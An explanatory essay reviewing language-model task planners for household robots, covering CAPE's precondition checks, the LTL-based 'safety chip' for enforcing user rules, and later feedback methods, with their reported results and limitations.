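Re-sampling had the highest kappa, 0.71, and the lowest correctness, 13.33%. Sundara Raman and colleagues write that the judges unanimously rejected its plans, but then its correctness would be 0%. Both published figures could be right if, for example, all five judges rejected ten of the plans and four of the five accepted each of the other two.

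Another mismatch concerns SayCan. In the longer preprint, Sundara Raman and colleagues describe its perfect version as guaranteed to choose executable skills, but only 10 of its 12 plans on Spot (83.33%) could run from start to finish.

In 2024, messages that explicitly stated the cause of an error made more difference on Spot than in VirtualHome. All 12 plans could run with these messages, compared with nine for each vaguer type of message, and correctness was about 12 points higher. Adding example corrections raised correctness by another 13 points. The new scoring rule lowered correctness without the examples but raised it slightly with them.

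The judges of the Spot trials assessed plans written in English, and the group assumed that every skill would work perfectly once its preconditions held. A robot can drop a cap or miss a handle even when its plan is sound. Ahn and colleagues measured the effect of such failures on SayCan by having raters also watch the robot at work. In the mock kitchen, 84% of its plans were correct but it completed only 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

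## What precondition checks leave out of a task's specification

The 2022 experiments included the chore "Empty dishwasher and fill dishwasher". In CAPE's plan, the robot opens the dishwasher, walks to the sink, turns on the faucet, and picks up and rinses a bowl. The planning model then proposes turning off the faucet, which fails because the robot is not near it. The correction is to walk to the faucet, and the plan ends there. The robot can carry out every step, but it puts nothing in the dishwasher and leaves the water running.

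A precondition describes when a skill can run. A robot near the faucet can turn it off, but being near it isn't a reason to. The reason has to come from what the person wants, a test of whether the chore is finished, or a rule against leaving water running. CAPE has none of these in a form that a program can check. In classical planning, a PDDL problem includes a checkable goal, the desired final state, and the planner looks for actions that lead to it. CAPE takes its preconditions from classical planning, but its goal appears only as the name of the chore in the prompt.

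Without a test for completion, a plan can also go on too long. For "Look at mirror", the open-loop planner stopped after five steps, the last of which was to look at the mirror. CAPE's plan has the same five steps and then nine more that no precondition rules out, in which the robot finds, turns to and looks at a face, some hair and a dress.

### Three hard tasks

In the appendix to the 2022 paper, Sundara Raman and colleagues discuss several tasks they consider intrinsically harder than the rest, three of which are hard for different reasons.

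The task "Entertain" doesn't specify whom to entertain, how, or for how long. One language model, curie, produced no usable step, and another, code-cushman-001, produced a plan that violated a precondition. An error message could help the second model find a step that runs, but it couldn't supply the details missing from the task.

"Take jacket off" assumes that somebody is wearing a jacket. Curie's plans for this task failed because an object was shut inside something, and code-cushman-001's failed because the robot wasn't holding an object. If the object was the jacket, a natural correction would be to fetch it, which is close to the opposite of taking it off. Something similar happened with "Take shoes off", where CAPE's plan has the robot walk to the shoes, take them off, and eventually put them in a closet.

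The task "Keep cats inside while door is open" failed because the door started closed. The instruction can be read as a rule that the cats must be inside whenever the door is open, and a closed door satisfies that rule without any action. But if the planner receives an error about the closed door, the obvious correction is to open it, which gives the cats a way out. The person may want the door open, for example to air the room, but neither the door's state nor any skill's preconditions show whether they do.

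Tellex's group suggests that models struggle with such tasks because they cannot observe the current state. Observation would help with the jacket, since a robot could see that nobody is wearing one, but it would help less with "Entertain", where the missing information is what the person has in mind.

Sundara Raman and colleagues name two main limitations in their 2024 paper: the method relies on known preconditions, and it assumes the robot executes its skills flawlessly. They propose having language models suggest preconditions and using other kinds of feedback, such as images, to recover from failed movements. These changes would make it easier to tell whether a step can run or has worked, but they would not give the robot a goal to check.

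### Turning rules into logic

The group next used re-prompting to address what a robot must not do. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) added a separate module to a language-model planner to enforce rules that a person gives in English. Shreyas Sundara Raman and Tellex are among the authors, and the paper appeared at ICRA in 2024, as CAPE did.

The module translates each rule into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A person who knows LTL then checks the translation. The researchers rely on earlier evidence that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one.

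One of their examples is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The module first picks out the phrases that refer to objects and matches each one to the closest entry in a list of known objects. It also replaces them with letters, which leaves "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". A language model translates this simpler sentence into LTL, and the module puts the objects back:

¬ is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

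The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot must not hold the pie until the salmon is in the freezer.

Even a translation this short can contain errors, so someone should check it. The person asked for the fridge, but the formula has the freezer, so in a kitchen where these are separate, the robot would enforce the wrong rule. The operator U also makes the rule stricter than the English sentence, because it requires the salmon to reach the freezer eventually, even if the robot never touches the pie. LTL has a weaker "until", written W, without that requirement, and Yang and colleagues use it for similar rules elsewhere in the paper.

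The module then converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with fixed transitions between them. For this rule, three states are enough:

| State | Meaning | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The salmon is not in the freezer and the robot has not picked up the pie | Putting the salmon in the freezer leads to "released"; picking up the pie leads to "violated" |
| Released | The salmon has been in the freezer | None; the robot may pick up the pie |
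| Violated | The robot picked up the pie too early | None |

Suppose the chore is to bring the pie to the table, and the planner proposes "grab pie" while the salmon is still on the counter. The robot is next to the pie and has a free hand, so CAPE would accept the step. The safety chip blocks it because the step would lead from the "waiting" state to "violated". A language model then uses the rules, the earlier steps, the blocked step and the relevant changes in the house to write an explanation. This goes into the planner's prompt, much like CAPE's error messages, and the planner proposes another step. If the planner tries to end the plan in the "waiting" state, the chip blocks that too, because the formula still requires the salmon to reach the freezer.

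Only the automaton checks whether a step breaks a rule. The researchers considered language models too unreliable to detect violations, so they used the language model only to explain the automaton's result.

A longer example from the robot trials has ten rules for the chore "deliver the book to the bookshelf". The chip blocks the planner four times. The robot may not visit the bedside table before the bookshelf, or pick up the book before turning on the coffee machine. After the robot has put the book on the shelf, the chip twice prevents it from stopping, first because it still has to visit the television and put some mail on the office table, and then because it has walked through the hallway and so must also visit a statue. The rules are deliberately arbitrary, so a model is unlikely to follow them by common sense.

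### How well the rules held

In VirtualHome, Yang and colleagues tested 20 household tasks with five rules each, adding the rules one at a time. They compared three agents that used GPT-4 for all language processing. The base agent received no rules, the second had them in its prompt in English, and the third used the safety chip. The "four room" experiment had only rules about visiting rooms, such as which to enter first or how many times the robot could enter one. The "mobile manipulation" experiment added rules about objects, with about 105 objects in each home.

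A run was successful if it could be carried out and ended in the goal state, and safe if the robot never broke a rule.

| Agent | Four room: success | Four room: safety | Manipulation: success | Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
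| Safety chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 completed almost every task but broke at least one rule in about four runs out of ten. Clearer wording made little difference.

The safety scores were perfect, but a chip with correct formulas and accurate information should score 100% by design, because the researchers defined an unsafe state using the same automaton that blocks unsafe steps. The 98% success rate is more informative, because a robot can follow most prohibitions by doing nothing. However, the tasks were easy for GPT-4, because its prompt included an example with the exact sequence of actions needed for a reworded version of the goal.

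The results with unchecked formulas better indicate how the chip might work without an expert. Mistranslated rules lowered safety to 84% and success to 76% in the four-room experiment. A wrong formula can allow actions the person wanted to forbid, and it can also block actions the task requires.

Yang and colleagues argue that a planner whose step is blocked without explanation is likely to choose a similar one, since its prompt hasn't changed. But none of the three agents blocks steps without giving a reason, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the explanations.

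### Trials on Spot

The researchers then gave Spot, the robot from the CAPE trials, two tasks with up to ten rules each, in a space with 23 objects and landmarks. They replaced the base agent with Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes a Python program to control the robot.

| Agent on Spot | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 34% |
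| Safety chip | 98% | 100% |

The second row is direct evidence of what precondition checks leave out. This agent had the rules in its prompt and a precondition checker, which ruled out actions such as picking up mail when the robot wasn't near it. It completed 98% of its tasks but broke a rule in about two thirds of them. 75% of its runs were safe when it had fewer than five rules, and none were safe when it had more than five.

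In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The two agents without the chip attempted it anyway and broke the rules. The agent with the chip stopped without entering an unsafe state. CAPE cannot deliberately do this, because its loop always looks for another step that can run.

The chip's guarantee depends on the formulas expressing what the person meant, and on the chip having accurate information about the state of the world and how each action will change it. In VirtualHome, the chip could read the state from the simulator. On Spot, the researchers assumed that there were no translation errors or mechanical failures. In the book example, the robot touches the coffee machine to satisfy the rule about turning it on, and the system apparently counts this as switching it on. If the machine stayed off, the formula would still hold in the system's record of the world.

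The guarantee also covers only rules that someone has thought of and that fit the available vocabulary of seven relations, such as "is open" and "is on". A rule that the robot must turn off anything it turns on would have caught the running faucet, but it would not have made the robot fill the dishwasher. LTL can also express that kind of goal, as something that must eventually be true, but in the safety chip it expressed only the rules, and the task was left to the language model.

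### The trade-off between formal and free language

*A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Tellex co-wrote, discusses this division of labor more generally in a review of methods that connect language to robot behavior. At one end of the range are methods that translate a command into a formal language with fixed symbols. These need less training data, people can inspect the result, and existing tools can prove that a plan satisfies it. But the symbols limit what a person can ask for. At the other end are neural networks that learn to turn words and images directly into movements. They can in principle represent much more of what people mean, but they need a great deal of data, and there is no clear way to prove them safe.

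The survey also distinguishes between descriptions of goals and actions. For "avoid the red room", a goal-based version is "not in the red room". An action-based version might be "north, north, west, west, north, north", which works only in one building and leaves out the reason for the route. Cohen and colleagues put CAPE among the action-based methods. They write that in such systems the language model has to keep track of constraints, order and conditions by itself.

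They cite the safety chip as an example of combining the two approaches, but add that it "only scratches the surface". One reason is that industrial robots have to meet a standard that, according to the survey, requires a mathematical proof of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about eleven years of continuous operation. Yang and colleagues explicitly excluded meeting that standard from the scope of their work. It is also difficult to tell from noisy and incomplete camera data whether a statement such as "the salmon is in the freezer" is true.

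The robot's skills are a further limit, because a clear request is little use if no combination of them can fulfil it. In an undated interview with the AI Institute, now the RAI Institute, Tellex called the list of things a robot can do "very limited" and hoped to expand it from five or ten things to a thousand. One of the six tasks in the CAPE trials was to iron a shirt, but Sundara Raman and colleagues name only eight of Spot's 14 skills, and ironing is not among those eight.

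### Newer sources of feedback

Some later systems reduce the need for a person to list conditions in advance. *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) gives a vision-language model a camera image after a failed action, and the model describes the scene, explains the problem and revises the plan. In a set of VirtualHome tasks, half of which had an unexpected change such as an already open microwave, the success rate was 50% without replanning and 94% with LERa. It stayed at 50% when the model received the failure signal but no image. On a real robot arm, the system replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials.

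The images also introduced new mistakes. The model sometimes mistook an open microwave door for a closed transparent one, and in a block-stacking simulation it moved blocks that were already in the right place. Pchelintsev and colleagues replace CAPE's written preconditions, but they still need a separate program to detect that an action has failed, and they still assume that the original plan would have achieved the goal if nothing had gone wrong.

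Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita (2026), in *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach*, added a test for completion. Their system has a language model divide a request into sub-tasks and write a condition for each, such as a mug being filled with coffee. If the condition is not true after the robot finishes its actions, the model revises the plan. The researchers tested the system on four household tasks in a simulator and report better overall performance than methods that start with knowledge of the task.

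This check would catch the empty dishwasher if the model wrote the right condition. For "set a place at the dining table", the system required a plate, a fork and a knife on the table, which matched the researchers' definition of success. Someone serving soup would have wanted a spoon. Because the same model interprets the request and writes the test, a plan based on a misunderstanding can pass. "Entertain" would be even harder to check, because conditions such as "is open" and "is on top" have little to do with whether people are enjoying themselves.
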